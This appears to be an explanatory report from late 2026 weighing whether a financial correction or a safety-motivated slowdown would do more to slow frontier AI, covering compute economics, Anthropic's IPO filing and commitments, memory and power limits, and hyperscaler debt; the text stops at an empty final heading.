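# Will a financial correction or a safety-motivated slowdown do more to slow frontier AI?

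## What would count as a financial correction or a safety slowdown?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google, Meta and xAI. By early December 2026, two pressures were working against rapid improvement in their models. Share prices had dropped sharply, and investors had grown warier of paying for the expansion. Some of the companies had also held back models or training runs on safety grounds, and Anthropic's chief executive was asking Congress to make every frontier developer wait. Which pressure will slow AI more depends a good deal on what counts as a financial correction or a safety slowdown.

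The main expense is compute, meaning specialised chips, the data centres that house them, and electricity. Developers use some of it to serve customers and the rest to build new models. Training begins with pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. Training compute is the total number of calculations in these stages. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed in October 2026, gave outsiders a rare look at how a developer divides its spending. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its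 compute goes to R&D*, calculated that serving customers accounted for at most 27% of that spending. At least $5.9 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

AI companies buy or lease much of this compute from other firms. The biggest sellers are the hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent). Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller specialists that rent out AI computing power and often borrow to build. Chipmakers, mainly Nvidia, supply both. Some of these suppliers also back AI companies financially. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases, according to research by the brokerage JM Financial, reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet*.

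In some AI deals, a chipmaker or cloud company takes a stake in an AI developer, which then commits to years of purchases from firms like the one that funded it. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, calls this circular financing (Quartz, 2026). Because suppliers fund some of the orders themselves, the European Central Bank (ECB) warned in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that the underlying demand is hard to gauge.

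### The financial ladder

"The bubble burst" can mean at least three things, and they form a ladder:

1. A price correction is a fall of at least 10% in share prices from a recent peak, whatever happens to spending.
2. An investment contraction is a sustained fall in spending on AI chips, data centres or model development.
3. A capability slowdown is a measurable fall in the rate at which the best models improve.

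A fall in a company's share price might not reduce its spending, because investors are paying each other less for existing shares and no cash leaves the company. The fall matters when the company needs to sell new shares or borrow, or when its board gets worried. A hyperscaler that pays for its data centres out of profits can ignore the market for quite a while.

That protection has weakened. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, expected the investment to outgrow operating cash flow and shift towards debt. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, noted that by November the ECB had found that free cash flow had turned negative during the year for most US hyperscalers. Free cash flow is the cash left after capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. So a price correction threatens spending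 more in late 2026 than it would have two years before. Even so, falling share prices did not lead at once to spending cuts. JM Financial's note of 27 November put the US chip index 40.1% below its 2026 peak, but also showed the projected capex of the four largest US cloud companies rising from about $730 billion in 2026 to $935 billion in 2027. These are projections, and the companies could still cut their spending.

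Capability also doesn't track investment closely. Anthropic says it buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a cut in orders takes a year or more to reach its researchers. In the meantime, a company can move chips from serving customers to training, or get more out of each chip. As an example of greater efficiency, the non-profit 80,000 Hours (2026) cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models rivalled the best American ones in early 2025, reportedly with a fraction of the training compute. Spending can also fall because chips have become cheaper, without any reduction in the amount of computation.

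Demand shortfall is a cause, not a rung. It means that customer revenue is too low, or growing too slowly, to pay for the capacity built, and it can happen without a panic. Anthropic's revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $46 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest compute deals with stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered. Kahn (2026) stressed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the customers can leave whenever they like.

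A financial correction could happen without a stock index crashing, for example if Anthropic's revenue only doubled and then leveled off. Anthropic would still owe most of the money it had committed to spend on compute. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, from IBTimes UK, cites Reuters reporting that about 80% of the spending in an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. For a few quarters this could even speed up research, because chips that customers didn't want would be available for training. Research would slow later, when the company could not sign the next contract or pay what it owed on the old ones. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic had more demand than compute.

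### The safety ladder

A safety-motivated slowdown is a delay or limit on training, internal use or release that someone adopts or imposes for stated safety reasons. "Safety" here covers what models might do or help people do, including misuse, loss of control and theft of the model itself. This ladder has four rungs:

1. A proposal asks for restraint and changes nothing yet.
2. A delayed release keeps a finished model from customers.
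3. Paused training postpones or stops the making of a new one.
4. A binding limit is a law, court order or enforceable agreement that the company cannot lift by itself.

The limit could be a series of checkpoints, at which a company must prove that it can control a model before making it more capable, or a slowly rising ceiling on training compute. 80,000 Hours describes both options and points out that checkpoints are only as good as the safety tests, while a compute ceiling doesn't limit gains in efficiency.

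Competition is the main reason a low rung may not lead to a higher one. A company that pauses alone loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. It loses more if AI systems take over AI research, because a rival then gains more than a month of progress from each month's pause. This process, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors that then do the same, is called recursive self-improvement. Proposals also need someone with the power to adopt them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to pace itself, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him. President Trump refused and Chinese officials were hostile, as the newsletter writer Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

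Amodei has a theory of how small steps lead to larger ones. He says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that rivals then take an interest in it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this works for particular practices, but thinks that the best practice on offer is still far from adequate and that Anthropic's racing also makes others race. The theory doesn't explain why rivals would copy a delay, which would require a larger sacrifice than copying a practice that helps them hire.

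The middle rungs can also have little effect on progress. A company that delays a release can keep using the model internally, perhaps to build the next one. A pause in one kind of training does not stop the others. Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run from November to January did not affect the models already on sale, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

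The financial ladder ends in a capability slowdown, while the safety ladder ends in a rule, which may not slow anything. For example, a binding compute ceiling would not limit any lab if it were set above what anyone planned to use. For a fair comparison, both pressures must be judged by whether the best models improved more slowly.

### Four hard cases

If a county bans new data centres because residents fear higher electricity bills, the ban belongs in a third category, other constraints. It isn't a safety slowdown, because safety was not the reason, or a financial correction, because funding was available. Such a ban might still slow AI more than any safety pledge has. In the November 2026 midterm elections, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres favoured restrictions, by JM Financial's count. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026)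 reports a UBS estimate that construction pauses could put around 30% of the US capacity additions expected in 2028 at risk. Real campaigns will mix concern about electricity bills with fear of AI, and the classification then depends on whether the measure would have passed on the first concern alone.

A training delay that also saves money is harder to classify, as with Anthropic's postponed run. The delay probably saves only a modest amount of cash, because Anthropic must pay for much of its compute anyway. Revenue is a more plausible financial motive. The company runs all its work on one shared pool of chips and cannot meet customer demand, so chips that are not pretraining a model in December could be earning money. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its makers intend).

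*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. But it concedes that the delay was already in the prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. On balance, the delay counts as a safety slowdown, because the stated reason fits the definition and Anthropic was not visibly short of money. The same announcement would be much less credible from a company that had just failed to raise funds.

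On 5 November 2026, two days after the midterms, the Nasdaq index entered a correction as investors anticipated more regulation and congressional oversight, as Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory*. Judged by its effect, this is only a price correction. If spending later contracts because of it, the underlying cause is the expected law, even if the law never passes. The resulting delay would count as a safety slowdown, with finance as the channel, if investors feared a safety law, but would belong in the third category if they feared a limit on construction. The November fall looks mostly like the second case, mixed with ordinary financial worry. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, tied it to voters' rejection of data centres, and Reuters also reported concern about financing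 and the returns on AI spending.

A shortage of chips or power would slow AI even if investors were eager and nobody had asked for caution. That slowdown also belongs in the third category. Chip rental prices help distinguish it from an investment contraction, because they rise when buyers are queuing for scarce chips and fall when buyers are cancelling orders. But a company that cuts its orders in 2027 may be short of chips in 2028, and by then the cause will look like scarcity. Such a slowdown should be classified by the decision that caused the shortage.

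### What would have happened otherwise?

The rule behind all four verdicts is a counterfactual: take one pressure away, leave everything else as it was, and ask how much sooner the same capability would have arrived. Let T be the date at which the best model reaches some fixed level of skill. The delay due to financial pressure is then

T (both pressures) − T (safety pressure only)

and the delay due to safety pressure is the same with the roles swapped.

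This rule fails when the pressures overlap. Suppose a company decides on safety grounds to delay a training run by three months, and its lenders would have forced the same delay. Either pressure alone would delay the run by three months, so removing one changes nothing and the rule attributes no delay to either. We can fix this by measuring each pressure's effect with and without the other, then averaging the two results. Finance adds no delay when the safety pressure is present and three months when it is absent. The same is true of safety, so each is assigned a month and a half. Economists call this average the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result among its causes.

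Nobody can observe what would have happened without the pressure, so estimates have to rely on plans a company put on record before the pressure began, rivals that didn't face it, and the trend in capabilities up to that point. All three are imperfect, and rivals in particular may speed up because another company paused.

Two people betting on which pressure will slow progress first would need to agree on several terms beforehand. The numbers below are one reasonable choice among many.

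1. They need a measure of capability and a trend fitted before the bet. One candidate is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A slowdown might mean that the best model stays three months or more behind the trend for half a year. The six warning signs that Brookings proposed in *Is there an AI bubble?* (2025), among them investment, construction times and adoption, would not do, because none of them measures what models can do.
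2. They must say whether unreleased models count. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and a measure of public models alone would have missed it for those months.
3. Finance wins only if an investment contraction came before the slowdown, for instance two quarters in a row in which the largest cloud companies spent less than a year earlier. Leases and outside vehicles have to go into the total, since part of the borrowing is what *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a BIS publication, terms "shadow borrowing", which mostly stays off the companies' balance sheets. The first official guidance for 2027 capex should come in late January.
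4. Safety wins only if a company or government delayed something that had a date on record, and someone outside the company can confirm both dates. The independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could do this.
5. If the third bin accounts for most of the delay, or if the trend never breaks, the bet is void.

The word "first" also favors the safety side of the bet, because a pause delays a training run immediately, whereas a cut in orders may take more than a year to affect one. A safety slowdown could therefore take effect first even if a shortage of money went on to slow progress far more.

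## How far does AI progress depend on growing spending?

A cut in AI spending slows progress only to the extent that progress depends on rising spending. Progress mostly does depend on it, although a cut takes time to have an effect, and AI systems that do research may weaken the link. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (range 4 to 6), according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year and that, since 2023, chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute. Measured in doublings, bigger budgets therefore account for about three quarters of the growth and better chips for the rest. If budgets stopped growing, better chips would still raise training compute by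 about half each year.

### How long does money take to become a better model?

Developers spend money on chips and use some of them to test new ideas in small experiments. Successful experiments yield better algorithms, which let the next training run get more out of each calculation.

How long a developer waits for chips depends on how many it wants. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated the level of investment at which each new obstacle appears and how long each takes to clear. The last two rows of the table come from other Epoch AI work.

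| Step | Compute investment at which it becomes necessary | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips from a cloud company | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |
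| Install chips after the sale | any | weeks to 6 months |
| Train a frontier model | any | up to about 9 months |

Training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that don't make economic sense. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so developers will soon have to replace that source of growth, probably by using more chips at once.

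Nobody has a good figure for how much experiments contribute to better algorithms. In a reply to Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay on the limits of compute growth, one reader guessed, with low confidence, that if companies froze both their compute and their hiring, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its pace. The reader expected this delay partly because companies would learn to use what they already had.

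Together, these delays mean that a cut in orders might take about two years to affect new models. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so if it stopped ordering in January 2027, it would start to run short in the first half of 2028. The first model trained on the smaller supply might appear in late 2028 or early 2029.

### A model of the link between compute and capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this chain into a small mathematical model. They measured capability by the time horizon on software tasks, using data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The model has four quantities:

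- Y is the time horizon at a 50% success rate.
- C is the compute that a developer uses for training.
- E is the compute that it uses for experiments.
- A measures the quality of the algorithms. If A doubles, a training run achieves what used to take twice the compute.

The first equation makes the time horizon depend on training compute and algorithms multiplied together:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. The second equation, a standard one in the economics of innovation, describes how algorithms improve over time:

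dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A larger λ means that extra experiments help more. A larger β means that new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Suppose that experimental compute grows steadily. If algorithms fall behind, the fraction rises and their growth speeds up, and if they run ahead the fraction falls and their growth slows. So it settles, within months at recent rates, where the top and bottom of the fraction rise equally fast:

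growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

With a fixed stock of chips, algorithms would go on improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

The third step takes growth rates in the first equation:

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Finally, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of all research compute, so that both grow at one rate, g. Substituting gives

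growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates. Since λ and β are constants, ε must have held steady too. If it stays steady, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. The paper estimates ε at about 0.454 and λ/β at about 0.95. With those values, a tenfold increase in training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long if algorithms don't improve, and about 7.7 times as long once a tenfold increase in experiments has improved them.

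"Growth" in these equations means growth in logarithms, so half of fivefold growth a year is about 2.2x a year (the square root of 5). At that rate, compute takes two years to grow as much as it used to in one. Growth of 2.5x a year would keep 57% of the old pace. After five years, compute would have grown 56-fold at half the old pace and 98-fold at 2.5x a year. If compute growth halved, a time horizon that had been doubling every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025, would double every fourteen months.

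### How good is the evidence for it?

The model predicts that, if algorithms stay fixed, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and 95% after a correction for the smaller models' different ratio of data to size. The trend flattened a little at the top.

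That is decent support for one step in the argument, but it covers only two families of models, as the authors stress, and it does not test whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. Historical trends can't settle that either, because staff numbers and budgets grew along with compute, and any of them could have contributed.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their model, AI then reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the period of slower growth.

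In one of the paper's checks, adding human researchers as a second input to algorithmic progress barely changes the result. Halving compute growth still cuts time-horizon growth by about 45%, if staff numbers keep rising 1.6-fold a year. In another check, allowing for the flattening at the top of the line increases the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon from two years to seven, because each further gain then needs more compute than the last. Since a slight bend in the data moves the forecast by five years, the direction of the effect is much more reliable than its size.

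### Can AI research make up for missing chips?

The model's most debatable assumption is that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. If AI systems that do research can substitute for chips, a financial correction would slow progress much less than the model implies.

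In thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Better methods have sped up AI progress before. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without that training, though compute growth did not double over the same period. Efficiency gains also continue. Tom's Hardware reported Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Part of that was a lower price, but whatever came from efficiency frees chips for research.

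Other evidence suggests that progress still depends on growing spending. If AI-led research were already speeding up progress by itself, the index should have begun to curve upwards, but Epoch AI still found a straight line in November 2026. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that reasoning training worked only once models had become large enough, and that it improves further with more compute. By Tom's Hardware's estimates, Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose from at least $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.9 billion a year later. Anthropic is unlikely to have increased this spending about fivefold if it expected AI-led research to substitute for chips soon.

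If compute growth slowed from 5x a year to 2.2x, the version of the model that includes researchers implies that effective research labour, human and AI together, would have to grow roughly 8.4-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold to keep the time horizon growing at its old pace. AI systems might manage that for a time, because a company can run many copies of a good model, but the copies run on the same chips that the experiments need. The equation also assumes that labour can smoothly replace experiments, which is optimistic because a team that can test only two ideas a week gains little from having twenty more.

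Estimates of algorithmic progress are too imprecise to settle the question. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3.5 each year, but their 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37, which is wide enough to include a large acceleration. Counting the research tasks that AI systems complete would not settle it either, because the answer depends on whether extra labour speeds up algorithmic progress when compute stays fixed. On balance, the assumption seems a fair approximation for a compute shortage that starts in 2027, but a weaker one for a shortage that starts in 2029, after AI systems have had two more years to get better at research.

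### Would compute growth slow without a crash?

Epoch AI's essay on lead times argues that the growth of AI compute will slow as investments get larger. The returns on AI are uncertain, so investors prefer to scale up in steps of perhaps tenfold, waiting for the resulting models to earn money before deciding on the next step. Each step takes longer than the last, because companies move from renting chips to building data centres and eventually chip factories. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait, although a caveat near the end of the essay implies eight months. At the growth rate when the essay was written, OpenAI would have owned a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the longer waits move that to about 2035.

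So far spending has sped up instead. The essay put growth in OpenAI's compute spending at 2.2x a year, but according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the year before. Gigawatt data centres also take about 2.1 years to build, which is at the short end of the estimated waits. This doesn't refute the argument, because the longest waits come at a scale that the industry is only now reaching. But the argument assumed that investors would wait for returns before committing more money, and many did not in 2026.

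A second limit is the world's total supply of AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic used only about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they have been able to grow faster than the total. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, if the two companies start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, they reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total supply. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require industry-wide capex to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The computing power of chips sold each quarter currently grows 2.5x a year. In Whitfill's model, a fall in annual compute growth from 4x to 2.5x would slow growth in the time horizon by about a third, even without a financial panic.

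Vladimir Nesov reached a similar conclusion from the cost of individual training systems. GPT-4 was trained on about 24,000 chips in 2022. The system that OpenAI planned for 2026 in Abilene, Texas, would have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips and cost $22–28 billion. Raw computing power would have grown about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55x a year, while costs grew about 2.35x a year. At that pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought impossible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once funding stops growing, computing power can grow only through better chips, whose gains he put at 1.4x a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022–2028 would take another 22 years, or about 19 using Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49x.

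Nesov added that models will run short of training text. Many recent designs switch on only part of the network for each word, which saves compute but requires more data. He estimated that the largest such model of 2028 would ideally train on 1,400 trillion tokens (word fragments), far more than the whole public web archive holds. *AI in 2030* argues that synthetic data and video could fill the gap. Nesov also doubted that reasoning training would create new abilities rather than bring out those already in the base model. That doubt is less persuasive after about 18 more months of steady gains on Epoch AI's index.

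Readers of *Slowdown After 2028* raised two good objections. One expected chip production to keep growing after budgets level off, for a combined 1.56x a year. Another pointed out that chipmakers' profit margins would shrink, making data centres cheaper. Nesov replied that even if margins vanished, this would shorten the 22 years by less than three. The slowdown would still happen if either objection were right, though a reader who accepted most of the argument expected progress to become obviously slower only in 2031 or 2032, two or three years after compute did.

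### Memory chips and electricity

Some limits would remain even if money and political will were plentiful. In late 2026 the tightest is the supply of memory chips. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made by stacking DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Three companies make about 90% of the world's DRAM. SK Hynix has sold all its DRAM and next-generation HBM through 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*, and prices of some memory chips have risen tenfold in a year. The company expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Micron's chief executive expects supply to be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

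Counterpoint Research expects DRAM production capacity to grow by 50% from 2026 to 2028, or about 22% a year. AI companies can take a larger share of it, but data centres will already use roughly 70% of global DRAM this year, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. Samsung expects HBM's share of DRAM production to rise from 20% in 2026 to nearly 30% in 2027, and some forecasters expect almost 40% by 2029. If that share reached 35% in 2028, HBM output would grow about 1.6x a year. Denser memory would add something to that, but the total computing power of AI chips sold could hardly keep growing 2.5x a year unless each calculation also came to need less memory.

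So the memory shortage may slow compute growth in 2027 and 2028 whatever investors do. It would also soften the effect of a modest fall in spending, because other buyers are waiting for any chips that one company gives up. Howell (2026) suggests in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that there could be overcapacity later, and new factories are due to open in 2028. If demand weakened at that point, cheap memory would let the surviving developers buy more compute with less money.

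Electricity constrains companies less uniformly, because a company can look for another site or generate its own power. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and the company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have five or six gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. IBTimes UK reported that in June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Anthropic has reportedly agreed to a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators. Buying generators avoids the wait for a slow grid connection, but it increases the spending needed for each unit of compute.

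### Which spending can stop quickly?

A developer short of cash can halt a training run in a day, but that saves little if it must pay for the chips anyway. On 10 November Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, as Observer reported in *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It must pay $70.7 billion of this in the year to September 2027. The company expects to pay another $150–175 billion under arrangements without fixed amounts, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

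Some of Anthropic's contracts are much easier to leave than others, according to a breakdown by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can end those deals only if the supplier commits a serious breach. Its five-year equipment leases with Broadcom, worth about $161 billion in rent, are just as hard to leave. But either side can cancel the SpaceXAI contract, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

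Short-term compute involves even less commitment. Anthropic buys it at higher prices when customers want more than its long-term contracts supply. It spent $5 billion this way in the third quarter, enough to turn the previous quarter's $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

These exits mean that a financial squeeze could reduce the compute available to Anthropic's researchers sooner than its 12-to-18-month ordering cycle suggests. At full delivery, the SpaceXAI contract costs about $3.1 billion a month, twice what Anthropic spent per month on all its compute in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would lose that capacity by mid-2027.

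Companies can also move chips between jobs without cancelling anything. Whitfill and colleagues assume that about a tenth of a developer's research compute goes into training its main models, and most of the rest goes into experiments. A company whose total compute had stopped growing could therefore shift chips from experiments to training and keep its largest runs growing fivefold a year for one or two years. Its main models would stay on trend during that time, but it would develop fewer and fewer new algorithms.

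When an AI company runs short of money, the effect on its research depends on the cause. If customers still want more than the company can serve, each chip moved from research to customers brings in revenue, and experiments are the easiest thing to cut. If the company is short of money because customers have left, researchers get the idle chips for as long as the company can pay for them.

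## How fragile is the financing of AI data centres?

The weakest borrowers in the AI build-out could lose their funding within weeks. The largest cloud companies, which spend far more, could probably keep spending at about the 2026 level for a year without borrowing. A financial shock would therefore halt growth in spending well before it caused a collapse, though it could bankrupt some smaller firms.

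### Who pays for the build-out?

At first the hyperscalers paid for much of their AI data centre construction out of profits. The Dallas Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, cites estimates that $500–600 billion has been invested since 2023, with a significant portion coming from retained earnings. Spending then outgrew those earnings. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives the capital expenditure of the five biggest spenders, mostly from company filings. The table shows it in billions of dollars.

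| Company | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

The 2026 column shows the companies' own forecasts, except for Microsoft's figure, which comes from analysts. No company had issued formal guidance for 2027, so the last column is Wachter and Wachter's estimate, based on evidence such as signed contracts and leases. The totals also include some spending on warehouses and offices. Alphabet later raised its 2026 forecast to as much as $205 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Big Tech Debt Flood Is Taking Over Risk In Market* (2026).

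In July, Goldman Sachs expected these five companies to spend about $750 billion in 2026 and generate roughly $778 billion in operating cash, according to Reuters' *Hyperscaler debt binge pushes yields up as investor demand cools* (2026). That would leave only about $28 billion for dividends, share buybacks or further growth in capex, so the companies borrow. Goldman put their borrowing at about a third of capex.

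### How much have they borrowed?

Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, reported that the Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October. Such debt made up nearly a third of all new investment-grade borrowing (by companies with good credit ratings) outside finance, up from less than 6% three years earlier. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), an article in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság, gave a lower figure for AI-related debt issued in 2026, above $500 billion, with $279 billion of it from hyperscalers, but cited no source.

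The five hyperscalers had sold $370.7 billion of bonds by 4 November, according to figures from the data company LSEG in Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*. The Bank of England expected their AI-related bond sales to exceed $305 billion for the full year, more than double the 2025 figure, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

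The totals differ mainly because they include different types of debt. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that the Fed includes private securities sold to large institutions but excludes another class of private placements. The newspaper's $279 billion could be right for a narrower definition or an earlier date.

Bonds are only part of what the companies owe. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes a common arrangement in which a hyperscaler and private investors set up a separate company to own a data centre. That company borrows the construction money, often from private credit funds, which lend outside the banks and public bond markets. The hyperscaler holds a minority stake, signs a long lease and may guarantee part of the debt. Lenders rely on the hyperscaler's rent, but most of the debt stays off the hyperscaler's balance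 sheet.

The Fed examined off-balance-sheet AI obligations at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. It found more than $1 trillion in leases that have not yet begun and more than $2 trillion in guarantees and other contracts (UA.News, *Fed finds over $3T in off-balance-sheet AI obligations*). The seven companies' ordinary debt should pass $800 billion by the end of the year. Adding that debt to the $3 trillion would exaggerate the danger, because the $3 trillion is a maximum spread over many years, and the companies pay on a guarantee only if something goes wrong. But the leases will require regular payments once they begin, and Moody's will then count them as debt (*Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, 2026).

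Suppliers also provide money, by taking stakes in their own customers (circular financing) and, in some cases, by arranging loans for chips. The chip designer Broadcom has been raising $60 billion of chip financing for Anthropic and others, and has outlined another large deal for OpenAI, according to Vossos (2026), *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise*.

Some large companies also guarantee the future resale value of chips. If a chipmaker does this, it takes on the risk that used chips become cheap, so a lender can make a larger loan. But used chips are most likely to become cheap when customers want fewer new ones, so the chipmaker would have to pay just as its own sales were falling.

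### What are central banks worried about?

Official concern has grown quickly. Fortune's *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* reported that in February Fed staff thought most technology firms had room to borrow because their debt was low. By November the Fed was examining AI debt at length, and 87% of the market contacts in its survey named AI as a risk, up from 50% in the spring. Only 23 people answered, and some of them were thinking of cyberattacks. The Fed noted that circular financing could help, because the richest companies would absorb losses that might otherwise hit weaker ones, but it could also leave the richest companies with much larger losses than their balance sheets suggest. The largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, their financing vehicles and utilities, according to Mint's *AI stocks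 face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026).

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread, though it found that spillovers between markets had been limited so far. The previous *Financial Stability Report* (2026), from July, found little evidence that AI companies were crowding out other borrowers. It also considered a hypothetical fall in AI shares that could cut UK GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026).

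Both central banks were warning about how far losses would spread, not predicting a crash. The Fed compared the AI build-out with the late-1990s broadband boom and thought it might soon surpass it. Wachter and Wachter think it already has. Capital spending by the five companies they study equals 2.4% of US GDP in 2026, compared with a telecoms peak of about 1.5%, although part of the AI money is spent abroad.

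### Which money would stop first?

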